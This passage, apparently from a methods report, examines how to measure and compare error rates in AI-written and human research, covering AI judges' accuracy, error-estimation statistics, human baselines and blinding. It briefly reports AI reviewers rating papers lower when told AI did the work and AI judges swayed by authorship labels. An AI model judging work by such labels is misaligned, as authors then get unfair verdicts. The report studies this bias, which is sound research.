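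A November 2026 study of Euclid's *Elements* comes close to this situation. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions three times, giving 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation and classified it as having the same citations as Heath's, following the same route in more or less detail, taking a different route, or containing an error.

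The judge flagged 29 proofs as wrong. Two experts reviewed all 29 and confirmed errors in 26, so the judge's precision was 90%, with a Wilson interval of about 74% to 96%. The three rejected flags concerned two propositions about square numbers. The judge had faulted the AI proofs for leaving out cubes, which Heath's text covers but the propositions don't mention.

The experts also read a random 18 of the 371 proofs that took a different route. They found no errors, though they considered four of the classifications borderline. By the exact version of the rule of three, finding no errors in 18 proofs rules out an error rate above about 15%, with 95% confidence. Up to about 55 of the 371 proofs could therefore still be wrong, about twice as many as the 26 confirmed errors. In that case, the judge would have caught only 26 of 81 wrong proofs, a sensitivity of 32%, even if all the proofs in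 the other unflagged classes are correct.

The experts' sample included none of the 998 proofs in those other classes. The 64 with the same citations as Heath's received very little checking of any kind, because the judge was told to accept a proof without examining its reasoning if the citations matched and referred only to earlier results. A proof can cite the right theorems and still be invalid, although most of these propositions are simple.

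After the study's main check, a separate AI audit looked for contradictions in the geometry, such as a point that has to be in two places at once. It found 11 errors in proofs that the main check had passed, and the experts confirmed all 11. The main check had therefore caught 15 of the 26 known errors, or 58%, and its true sensitivity is lower if both checks missed other errors.

The geometry audit covered only the proofs that took a different route from Heath's, and it found errors in 11 of 381, or 2.9%. The same error rate in the 932 proofs that followed Heath's route would add about 27 errors and double the total. The actual number is probably lower, because following a known proof leaves less room for new mistakes, but checking a sample of about 100 would have given better evidence than this reasoning.

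A few undetected errors would hardly affect the study's main subject, which earlier results AI proofs cite, but they matter more for its error rate of 1.9% and its comparison with newer models. The judge flagged none of the 930 proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so Li and colleagues write that these models avoided errors entirely. But if three of those proofs were wrong, a judge with a sensitivity of 32% would still have a 31% chance of flagging none.

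Auditing both the flagged and the passed items avoids this bias and can also reveal problems with the flags. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect, then had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample without seeing the labels. Claude disputed one of 52 "correct" labels, but found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled "incorrect". A second audit suggested that Lean had often rejected mathematically sound steps because of how the AI system had coded them. The team then removed the kinds of failure that consisted mostly of such rejections. Claude also misses some errors, so some of the 20 proofs may in fact be incorrect.

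### Planting errors to estimate how many are missed

A team can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain undetected in a set of papers. Suppose it plants 20 errors and the checkers find ten of them, along with 15 real errors. If the checkers also found half of the real errors, there are about 30 real errors in all, and about 15 are still undetected. The Wilson interval for ten out of 20 is 30% to 70%, which puts the total number of real errors between about 21 and 50.

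This estimate is too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. A planted error may be an obvious contradiction, while an AI system's own mistakes are often in fluent, plausible passages. The corrected papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected contain unintentional errors rather than planted ones. But the collection includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it lacks the ones that are hardest to find.

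Planting errors works for both human and AI checkers, and would be a useful test of the GPT-5-based checker behind *To Err Is Human*. Researchers should also give the checkers some papers they have good reason to believe are correct, to estimate specificity.

### Comparing two independent checkers

The second method needs no planted errors. Suppose one checker finds 12 errors in a paper and another, working independently, finds 10, with 6 in common. The second checker found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests it has a sensitivity of 50%. If its 10 errors are half of the total, the paper has 20. Together, the checkers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain undetected.

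In general, the estimated total is

(errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the checkers had four errors in common instead of six, it would be 30, and with eight it would be 15. Both lists must also contain only real errors. A false alarm raised by only one checker increases that checker's count but not the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

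A more serious problem is that some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a paper has ten obvious errors, each of which a checker has an 80% chance of finding, and 30 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. Each checker will find about 11 errors, and they will have about seven in common. The formula then gives a total of about 18, less than half of the true 40. The overlap is large mainly because both checkers found the obvious errors, but under the formula, a large overlap implies that they found most of the errors.

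AI checkers may be especially likely to make the same mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared one run of each of the four commercial models on another benchmark, of 200 proofs, and found that all four had mislabelled the same 26. Each model typically gets between 20% and 28% of these proofs wrong. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be wrong on fewer than one proof in 200. Some of the benchmark's labels may be faulty, which would also make the models appear to fail together. In either case, agreement between two AI models doesn't amount to two independent checks. A human expert and an AI system may be a better pair, as long as the expert doesn't see the AI's list first.

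When checkers share blind spots, the formula usually underestimates the total number of errors, so it is better to treat the result as a minimum. In the first example, that would mean at least four unseen errors.

### Combining many AI verdicts with a few expert ones

In the third method, an AI system judges every claim and experts judge a small random sample that includes both claims the AI system flagged and claims it passed. Researchers compare the error rates that the AI system and the experts find in the sample, then correct the AI system's overall rate by the difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general form of this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*.

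Suppose an AI checker flags 800 of 4,000 claims, or 20%. Experts then check a random 200 of the claims, including 44 that the AI had flagged. They find that 25 of those 44 are wrong, along with 6 of the 156 that the AI had passed, or 31 in total. The AI therefore overcounted by 13 errors in this sample, or 6.5% of the 200 claims, so the corrected rate for the whole collection is 20% − 6.5% = 13.5%.

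The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, barely narrower than the experts' sample alone would give. The AI and the experts disagreed on 25 of the 200 claims, nearly as many as the experts found wrong, so the AI's verdicts on the other 3,800 claims add little. If they had disagreed on only five, the margin would be about 2.5 points, and experts working alone would need to check about 800 claims to match it. The method saves expert time only when the AI checker is accurate, but the experts' random sample keeps the result unbiased even when it isn't.

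Researchers can also use the experts' sample to estimate the AI checker's sensitivity and specificity, then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula, as Lee and colleagues do in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the checker's overall rate, which matters a great deal when experts have checked only a few dozen claims.

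Both versions assume the experts' verdicts are correct. If the experts in the example missed a tenth of the wrong claims and never rejected a correct one, the true rate would be about 15% instead of 13.5%. If they missed as large a share as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, the true rate would be over 40%.

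## How often human research is wrong

Authors have withdrawn about one in 400 papers on the preprint server arXiv because of a serious error. An AI checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of a sample of published machine-learning papers. Both figures may be right, because authors withdraw a paper when they have given up on all of it, while the checker counted even a wrong cross-reference. Most other human error rates fall between these two, and the right one to compare with an AI error rate depends on what the AI rate counts.

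### Theorems in a leading journal

Mathematicians have strong opinions about how often published proofs fail, but few measurements. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an online essay that collects such opinions, cites a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*. He thought that most new results in the papers under review were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Another mathematician put the share of badly flawed papers at about 1%. The essay also retells a story that Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting mistakes in David Hilbert's papers for his collected works, and repaired all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. If such cases are typical, wrong proofs of true theorems are far more common than false theorems. But people retell the striking cases, so a collection of them can't be used to estimate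 an error rate.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides data on the narrower question of how often a printed theorem is false exactly as worded. The team translated into Lean the main theorems of 50 of the 207 papers that the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026. They reviewed each translation by hand and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit it. In seven of the 50 papers (14%), the audits found a missing assumption without which the theorem is false.

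Most of these omissions are trivial. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials fails for polynomials of degree 2, a case that the printed statement doesn't exclude. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao left it implicit that a certain set must have at least one element. A specialist would assume either condition automatically. The team's own review had already caught slips in two more papers, one of which used "least" instead of "greatest" in a definition. That makes nine papers with a slip, or 18%.

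The 50 papers are not a random sample, because the team started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean. It had graded all 207 papers for difficulty from 1 to 5, and the 50 it translated included 36 at level 1 and none of the 74 at levels 4 and 5. Theorems that take more definitions to state probably give authors more chances to leave something out, so the rate for the whole journal may be higher. Even if the sample were random, the Wilson interval would be 7% to 26%.

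The audit checked the statements of the theorems, not their proofs. By 2 October 2026, users of a public leaderboard had submitted accepted Lean proofs, largely AI-generated, for 40 of the 50 corrected statements. Assuming the translations are right, at least 80% of the theorems are therefore true with the missing conditions added, and up to 20% could be false. The ten without a Lean proof are not especially suspect, since several theorems in the collection depend on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is over ten thousand pages long and has never been formalized. As in the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean proofs don't show that the printed proofs are correct.

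The audit also measured how well people translate theorems into Lean. In 11 of the 50 papers, or 22%, it found mistakes in the team's translation that mathematicians with Lean experience had missed in careful review. Browning and colleagues corrected these mistakes before release. They also report that contributors to FormalConjectures, a public library of 3,604 formal statements, have merged 511 fixes for wrong translations. That is about 14% of the statements if each fix concerned a different one.

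### An automated scan of mathematics papers

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) covers far more papers. Igor Rivin, a mathematician at Temple University, used GPT-5 and Claude to build a system that reviews mathematics papers on arXiv. The system reported errors in 3.6% of papers in geometric topology, 6.1% in category theory, 9.6% in numerical analysis, 11.4% in dynamical systems and 13.6% in history and overview.

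Rivin does not report checking a sample of these detections by hand or running the system on papers known to be correct, so the system's precision and specificity are unknown. He writes that he began with mathematics because he could validate the results better there, and that the system found errors in his own papers, but he gives no counts for either. If the specificity were 88.6%, false alarms alone could produce the 11.4% for dynamical systems. The AI graders in the Ramanujan Challenge had a specificity of only 72%.

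The verdicts also mix several kinds of failure. The system compares each paper's argument with one from an AI model. Rivin lists seven papers by Leonhard Euler that the system counted as erroneous. It judged Euler wrong and the model right in two, both wrong in four, and the paper incomplete in one. When a model has failed to prove a result, its objection to someone else's proof deserves less trust. The system also judged both Dirichlet and the model wrong on a Dirichlet paper whose main theorem, Rivin notes, is valid.

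Some of Rivin's figures conflict. The total number of papers is over 37,000 in the abstract, over 65,000 in the conclusion and 48,996 when the rows in the table of results are added up. Category theory has an error rate of 6.1% in that table and 0% in the introduction and discussion. For now it is safest to treat Rivin's figures as rates of AI flags. A blind review of a few hundred flagged and unflagged papers would show how many of the flags are real errors.

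### Withdrawals and retractions

arXiv lets authors withdraw a paper and give a reason. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected these withdrawals up to September 2024 in a dataset called WithdrarXiv, which has over 14,000 papers. They used GPT-4 to sort the authors' comments into ten categories, and its labels agreed closely with their own on a hand-labelled sample. The largest category, with 6,018 cases, was serious errors of fact or method, including broken proofs. Others were unfinished work (3,143 cases) and papers that a later publication had absorbed (2,843).

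arXiv had about 2.5 million papers at the time, so authors had withdrawn about 0.6% of them for any reason and 0.24% because of a serious error. The second figure may be slightly too high, since some papers appear in the data more than once. Rao and colleagues also give rates for some fields, including 1.3% for machine learning, 4.7% for combinatorics and 8.0% for differential geometry. It is hard to see how these fit with an overall rate of 0.6%, and they may have narrower denominators, so the 8% in particular shouldn't be quoted without checking how it was worked out.

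A paper is withdrawn for error only if it is wrong, somebody notices, and the author decides to withdraw it. The withdrawal rate is the product of these three probabilities. If 1% of papers are seriously wrong, readers find half of those errors, and half of the authors then withdraw their papers, the rate is 0.25%. It is also 0.25% if 25% of papers are wrong, readers find a tenth of the errors, and a tenth of those authors withdraw. A reader can't tell from the withdrawal rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

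Many errors are never noticed, because most papers have few careful readers, and many that are noticed don't lead to a withdrawal. An author who learns of a mistake can post a corrected version instead, and some authors will disagree with the criticism or will have left research. Journal retractions leave out most honest mistakes for the same reasons. They also include some papers with no mistake in them, because a plagiarized paper may be correct. According to Rao and colleagues, plagiarism is one of the main reasons for retraction in studies of journals, but it accounts for only 136 of the arXiv withdrawals.

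### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

The GPT-5-based checker in *To Err Is Human* is at the other extreme, because it looks for every objective mistake in a paper, however small. Federico Bianchi of the company Together AI and his colleagues ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading conferences, and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 2,481 papers had at least one flagged mistake. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in formulas, derivations or proofs.

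The team then read all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Many false alarms came from unusual notation or from faulty PDF conversion, which could drop a square root sign, for example. To measure sensitivity, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five papers by its own members, and the checker found 60% of them. Multiplying 4.66 by the precision and dividing by the sensitivity gives about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the sensitivity was measured on planted errors. The 60 papers also all had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so the precision may be different in ordinary papers.

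The mistakes in this study range from small to serious. In one paper, the number of optimization steps was 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. In another, a reviewer constructed a counterexample to the theorem, and in a third, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. The checker marked a mistake as "potentially substantive" if it might change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a typical reader. About 27% of the sampled papers had at least one such mistake, with rates of 24% for ICLR, 31% for NeurIPS and 36% for TMLR.

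That 27% is the better figure for a reader who wants to know whether a paper is reliable, but it is less certain than the count of all mistakes. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, human reviewers called 86 substantive and the checker called 76, but only 62 were in both groups. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves.

The average number of mistakes per paper has gone up. For NeurIPS, it rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. For ICLR, it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and for TMLR, from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this, because the NeurIPS figures also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

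AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause of the increase in mistakes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the papers in the earliest NeurIPS and ICLR samples predate it, and many of the 2025 papers probably contain text, code or derivations written with AI help. But the field also grew, with ICLR submissions rising from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026, and hurried authors and overworked reviewers would let more mistakes through even without AI. Some authors will also have used AI to find mistakes before submitting. The study didn't compare papers whose authors used AI with papers whose authors didn't, so it can't separate these effects.

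The choice of year can determine whether an AI system appears more or less accurate than people. A system that made five mistakes per paper would do better than NeurIPS authors did in 2025 but worse than they did in 2021. The earlier papers are the safer control for a comparison with unaided people, although the AI system may have seen them in training and their topics are older.

Mathematics now has the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some authors presumably use AI without acknowledging it. A "human" control sample drawn from late-2026 preprints will therefore include a good deal of AI work. WithdrarXiv, which covers 1991 to 2024, is much less affected.

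### Replications in empirical science

In a *replication*, researchers test an earlier study's claim with new data. In the best-known large project, published in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026, *The Quantification of Replicability*). The original studies had reported statistically significant effects 97% of the time, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large on average. In a later project on laboratory studies of cancer, 40% of 97 positive effects replicated, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original.

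*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effort from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. Researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%, and the rate is 49% when each paper counts equally. The team chose papers at random, but it included only positive findings and could attempt only the replications for which it had money, data and willing researchers.

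The replication rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the same replications and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as part of the evidence for itself. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's confidence interval, a test that a replication can fail by finding a larger effect. Alongi and colleagues report that four definitions gave rates from 61% to 83% in an earlier project on 18 economics experiments.

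Some of the 45% of claims that did not replicate may still be true. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, use a different population in which the effect is weaker, or contain mistakes. Replications found a significant effect in the opposite direction for only 24 of the 274 claims. For another 98, they found no significant effect, which is weaker evidence against the original claim.

Many replications could fail even if every original claim were true, because a real effect can be smaller than first reported. *Power* is the chance that a study gets a significant result when the effect is real. The replications were large, with a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as big as the original one. But the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A study with 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25 has only about 45%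 power to detect one of 0.10. If the original papers were right that every effect existed but wrong about its size, and the true correlation was always 0.10, more than half of such replications would fail.

Researchers can overestimate an effect without doing anything improper. Journals mostly publish significant results, and a small study of a weak effect reaches significance only when chance makes the effect look large. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) uses a statistical model that leaves out measurement error, differences between the original study and the replication, and *p-hacking*, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The model still predicts the low replication rates fairly accurately. A low replication rate is therefore not proof of misconduct, though this doesn't prove that p-hacking is rare. The model also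 estimates that 30% of psychology findings that only just reached significance have less than a one in 20 chance of replicating.

A successful replication doesn't prove a claim is right, either. If both studies used the same misleading questionnaire, they will reach the same wrong conclusion.

Repeating the original analysis on the original data is closer to a test for mistakes, because chance and changed circumstances no longer matter. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) did this for another part of SCORE in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. Of the 143 papers they could assess, they reproduced the results of 54% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, leaving 26.5% whose results they could not reproduce even approximately.

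Those 143 papers came from a random sample of 600, of which only 144 had data available. Of the 600, about 18% passed the looser test, 6% failed it and 76% went untested. Researchers who share their data may well be more careful than those who don't, in which case the 26.5% failure rate is too low for the literature as a whole. SCORE also tested whether claims survive when other researchers choose their own way of analysing the same data, and only about a third did, according to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026). That test is much harder to pass, because two reasonable analyses can disagree without either containing a mistake.

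### Citations that misstate their source

Researchers have measured misleading citations in medicine since the 1980s by comparing sentences with the sources they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations. A "quotation" here is any statement with a reference attached. The review estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and that 8.0% seriously misrepresent the source. A serious error might be a claim about the causes of a disease that cites a paper only about its treatment. A minor one is "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

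The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Many of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references they looked up, but authors often cite the same reference more than once. If a paper cites 100 references 156 times and 25 of those quotations are wrong, the rate is 25% per reference and 16% per quotation. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a total error rate of 25.4%. When Jergas and Baethge recalculated the rate for the same 28 studies, using an estimated number of quotations as the denominator, it fell to 17.0%. The 2025 analysis found no change over four decades, so the difference between the 2015 and 2025 headline figures does not show that authors became more careful.

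Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and found an error rate of 14.5%. He excluded citations of a review instead of the original study, which some researchers count as errors even though the statement may be accurate. Rates vary so widely between studies that Baethge and Jergas expect a new one to find anything from 5% to 46%. Human checkers agreed fairly well in the seven studies that measured their agreement.

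The data end in 2022, so AI writing tools can have had almost no influence on them. They are a good baseline for how often authors represent real sources correctly, but they provide little information about references to papers that don't exist, which need a separate baseline.

### Test problems written by experts

A human error rate can change when someone checks the work again. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems and answers in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and other experts reviewed them. In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

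In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. The list of changes includes 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, and 338 problems remain, so 147 of the original 350 had errors. Of the 50 hardest problems, 19 had errors.

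The problems in the 2024 subsample may have been better than the later ones, and the two reviews may have used different standards. But if 42% of the subsample also had errors, the human second reviewers found only about one in eight of them, well below the roughly 30% of errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught. Expert reviewers can evidently miss many errors in difficult answers, so human base rates that rely on expert review are probably too low.

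These are test problems, each written to have a single answer that a computer could check. People may take less care over a benchmark problem than over a theorem they publish under their own name, so 42% is a poor guide to the error rate of published mathematics.

### Matching human rates to AI rates

The table gives rates of error or failure, so the figures for replication and reproduction are those for studies that did not succeed.

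| Human work | Rate | What counts as an error | Denominator | Checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems in *Annals of Mathematics* | 14% | Missing assumption that makes the printed theorem false | 50 papers | AI audit, then the team | Easiest theorems to state; proofs not covered |
| Human translations of those theorems into Lean | 22% | Mistake in the formal statement | 50 papers | AI audit, then the team | Same selection |
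| Mathematics papers on arXiv | 4% to 14%, by field | AI verdict of "wrong" or "incomplete" | 48,996 papers | AI system | No reported check of the verdicts |
| Withdrawals from arXiv | 0.24% | Withdrawal because of a serious error | About 2.5 million papers | Authors and their readers | Most errors never lead to a withdrawal |
| Machine-learning papers | 4.66 mistakes per paper; 27% of papers with a potentially substantive one | Any objective mistake | 2,500 papers | GPT-5-based checker | Missed 40% of planted errors; AI use in recent papers |
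| Replications in social science | 45% | No significant effect in the original direction | 274 claims | New studies | Real effects can fail |
| Reproductions in social science | 26.5% | Result not even approximately the same | 143 papers | Repeat of the analysis | No test of 76% of the sample |
| Quotations in medicine | 16.9%; serious errors 8.0% | Source does not support the statement | About 32,000 quotations | Human readers | Results vary widely between studies |
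| FrontierMath problems | 42% | Error that led to a correction or removal | 350 problems | AI-assisted and human review | Test problems, not research papers |

The 14% for the *Annals* is a fair comparison for the share of AI-written theorems that are false as printed, provided the same kind of audit finds the missing conditions. The audit didn't examine proofs, so the 14% isn't a fair comparison for the share of AI proofs that fail. For AI systems that translate theorems into Lean, the 22% is the human figure to compare against. It suggests that a system with mistakes in a fifth of its translations would do about as well as experienced people before their final round of checks.

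arXiv's 0.24% looks close to the 0.4% of manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew from its October release, but the follow-up periods are up to 33 years and one day. Rivin's rates and the machine-learning figures are comparable only with results from the same checker, run on AI-written papers in the same field and of similar length.

Two figures from the Kosmos evaluation have plausible human counterparts. Experts failed to confirm 14.5% of the system's data-analysis statements. They used the same data as Kosmos, so the relevant human figure is the 26.5% for reproductions, not the 45% for replications. The match is loose because the SCORE team repeated the original authors' analysis, while the Kosmos experts could choose a different one.

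The experts also rejected 18% of the Kosmos statements about the literature, almost the same as the 16.9% for quotations in medicine. But the experts judged whether published research supported each statement, while the medical studies checked only the source the author had cited. To compare the two rates directly, someone would have to check each reference in Kosmos's reports.

The 42% error rate for FrontierMath is most naturally compared with the error rate that an equally thorough review would find in problems and answers written by AI systems. The errors also affect AI scores on the older version of the benchmark, where a system would have lost the point for correctly answering a problem whose answer key was wrong.

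## How to compare AI and human error rates fairly

The human error rates in the previous table were not meant as controls for AI work, so each comparison needed a caveat about definitions, fields or checkers. A team that plans its comparison in advance can avoid most of these caveats. Suppose it wants to know whether an AI system or human mathematicians make more mistakes when proving lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a main theorem.

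### One question and one list of tasks

A study of whether AI makes "more mistakes" than humans should define its question before the team sees any results. For example, it could ask whether a first-draft proof by an AI system is more likely than one by a postdoctoral researcher in the field to contain an error that takes a specialist over an hour to fix. Otherwise, the team can choose whichever definition gives the answer it hoped for. That choice can change the result substantially. The SCORE replications had success rates from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 definitions was used.

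The AI system and the mathematicians should attempt the same lemmas, and the team should list them before anyone starts. If the system's developer chooses the AI tasks, it will probably choose ones the system handles well, and the AI error rate will be too low. If the human proofs come from published papers, the human error rate will be too low, because mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts.

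The lemmas should also be unpublished. Adamczewski and Bloom list contamination as a weakness of announced AI results, since a solution may already be in the literature and so in a model's training data. A system that recalls a published proof will probably make fewer errors than one that has to find its own, which again makes the AI error rate too low.

The two sets of proofs should also be at the same stage of review. Suppose that 20% of first drafts are wrong, whether AI systems or people write them, and that refereeing removes half of the errors. Comparing AI drafts with refereed human papers would make AI systems look twice as error-prone as people. Comparing AI proofs that had passed a company's filter with unrefereed human drafts would favour the AI systems.

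### Hiding who wrote each proof

The team should then mix the proofs together, remove the names and not tell the checkers how many came from each source. Checkers who know that a proof is AI-written may read it more suspiciously, or more leniently if they are enthusiastic about AI, so knowing the source can bias the result either way. Suppose 10% of both sets are wrong, and checkers find 60% of the errors in proofs they believe to be AI-written but only 40% in proofs they believe to be human. The measured error rates will be 6% for the AI proofs and 4% for the human ones, although the true rates are equal.

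The best evidence on blinding comes from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies of 83 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the outcomes. Treatments looked better to the unblinded assessors, with an odds ratio about 14% lower on average than with blinded assessors. The odds ratio is a measure of effect, and lower values here favour the treatment.

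The size of the bias from skipping blinding seems to depend on how much judgement an outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average effect in studies that pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but a 36% lower odds ratio for subjective outcomes. Mathematics probably has a similar divide. Checkers can confirm a counterexample by calculation, whether an AI or a human found it, but they need judgement to decide whether a gap in a proof is minor. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* reports that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable for subjective outcomes, so a team can't skip blinding and subtract a standard correction later.

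Labels also affect judgements of AI writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers comparing literary texts chose the AI version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. For AI judges, the rate rose more than twice as much, from 29.8% to 64.1%. These experiments concern style, so they don't show that labels change how many mistakes a checker finds.

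Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, ran a closer test with 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, changing only each paper's statement of how AI was used. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said that no AI had been used. Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research made no significant difference. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has run the same test with human reviewers.

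### When checkers recognize AI prose

Removing names may not be enough to hide whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), human researchers and three AI systems wrote one-page research plans from the same eight briefs, using the same template. ChatGPT then corrected typos and grammar in the human plans. Four human reviewers still correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, though individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader correctly identified 108 of 120 introductions to research papers.

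Other studies have found much lower recognition rates. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues showed abstracts to 69 readers trained in machine learning or a related subject and asked a randomly chosen group of them to guess how much an AI model had contributed. This group couldn't reliably tell which abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, but their beliefs about authorship still influenced their ratings. Recognition probably depends on the model, the length of the text and the reader's experience, so a team should measure it in its own study.

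Partial blinding still helps. If the only source of bias is what checkers believe about authorship, the share of the bias that remains is

share of AI work recognized + share of human work recognized − 1

With the recognition rates that Liu and colleagues measured, 0.79 + 0.72 − 1, or 51%, of the bias would remain. In the example with measured rates of 6% and 4%, this blinding would bring the rates closer together, to about 5.6% and 4.6%. The remaining share would be 21% with the lecturers' recognition rates and 80% with the informed reader's.

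Blinding may not work at all for AI checkers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both correctly identified whether AI or a human wrote each of the 32 plans, and both scored the AI plans about one point higher out of five.

After each verdict, the team can ask checkers who they think wrote the proof, to measure how well blinding worked. These guesses are imperfect evidence, since a checker may decide that a proof is AI-written because it contains an odd mistake. But asking before the verdict would make authorship harder to ignore.

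### What rewriting in one style costs

The team could also have an AI editor rewrite every proof in the same style. This would hide some cues and might remove an unfair advantage for fluent writers, since *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites evidence that language proficiency influences human peer reviewers.

But rewriting can change what the checkers are judging. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers rated AI-edited human abstracts more favourably than the originals or fully AI-generated ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) compares human peer reviews with AI-polished versions, and an AI judge found technical information in some of the polished versions that the originals lacked. Two human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts on a sample of 50.

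An editor that adds information can also repair an argument or break one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 human proofs are wrong. If the editor repairs 10 of them and introduces mistakes into 20 sound ones, perfect checkers will measure a human error rate of 6% instead of 5%. Rewriting the AI-written proofs too doesn't guarantee that the distortions cancel out. Those proofs may change less because they are already close to the editor's style. Checkers can rule out introduced mistakes by comparing each flagged passage with the original. Finding repairs takes more work, because someone has to compare a sample of whole proofs line by line.

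Some cues would survive the rewriting. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, found that language models could often narrow down a paper's likely author from its title and abstract, even without cues from style or citations. The reviewers in the study by Liu and colleagues mentioned unrealistic timelines and irrelevant methods as signs of AI authorship, which an editor could not remove without changing the plan. For most studies, a shared template and light correction of typos seem a better compromise than full rewriting, provided the team also measures how often checkers guess the author correctly.

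### Equal checking and equal chances to revise

Every checker should judge both AI and human proofs. If one panel reads the AI proofs and another reads the human ones, whichever group gets the stricter panel will look worse. Replacing human reviewers with AI ones for only one group would also change how much checking that group gets. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human reviewer does.

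Equal checking time is harder to define, because it can mean equal time per proof or per page. If AI proofs run to ten pages and human proofs to five, an hour for each proof gives the AI proofs half as much time per page. Checkers will probably miss a larger share of the AI errors, which would make the measured AI error rate too low. Equal time per page avoids this but requires more hours on the AI proofs.

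The checkers also need one definition of an error that they can apply without knowing the author. Applying a stricter standard to either side raises that side's rate. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked referees to judge borderline cases by whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix the flaw without anyone reviewing the correction.

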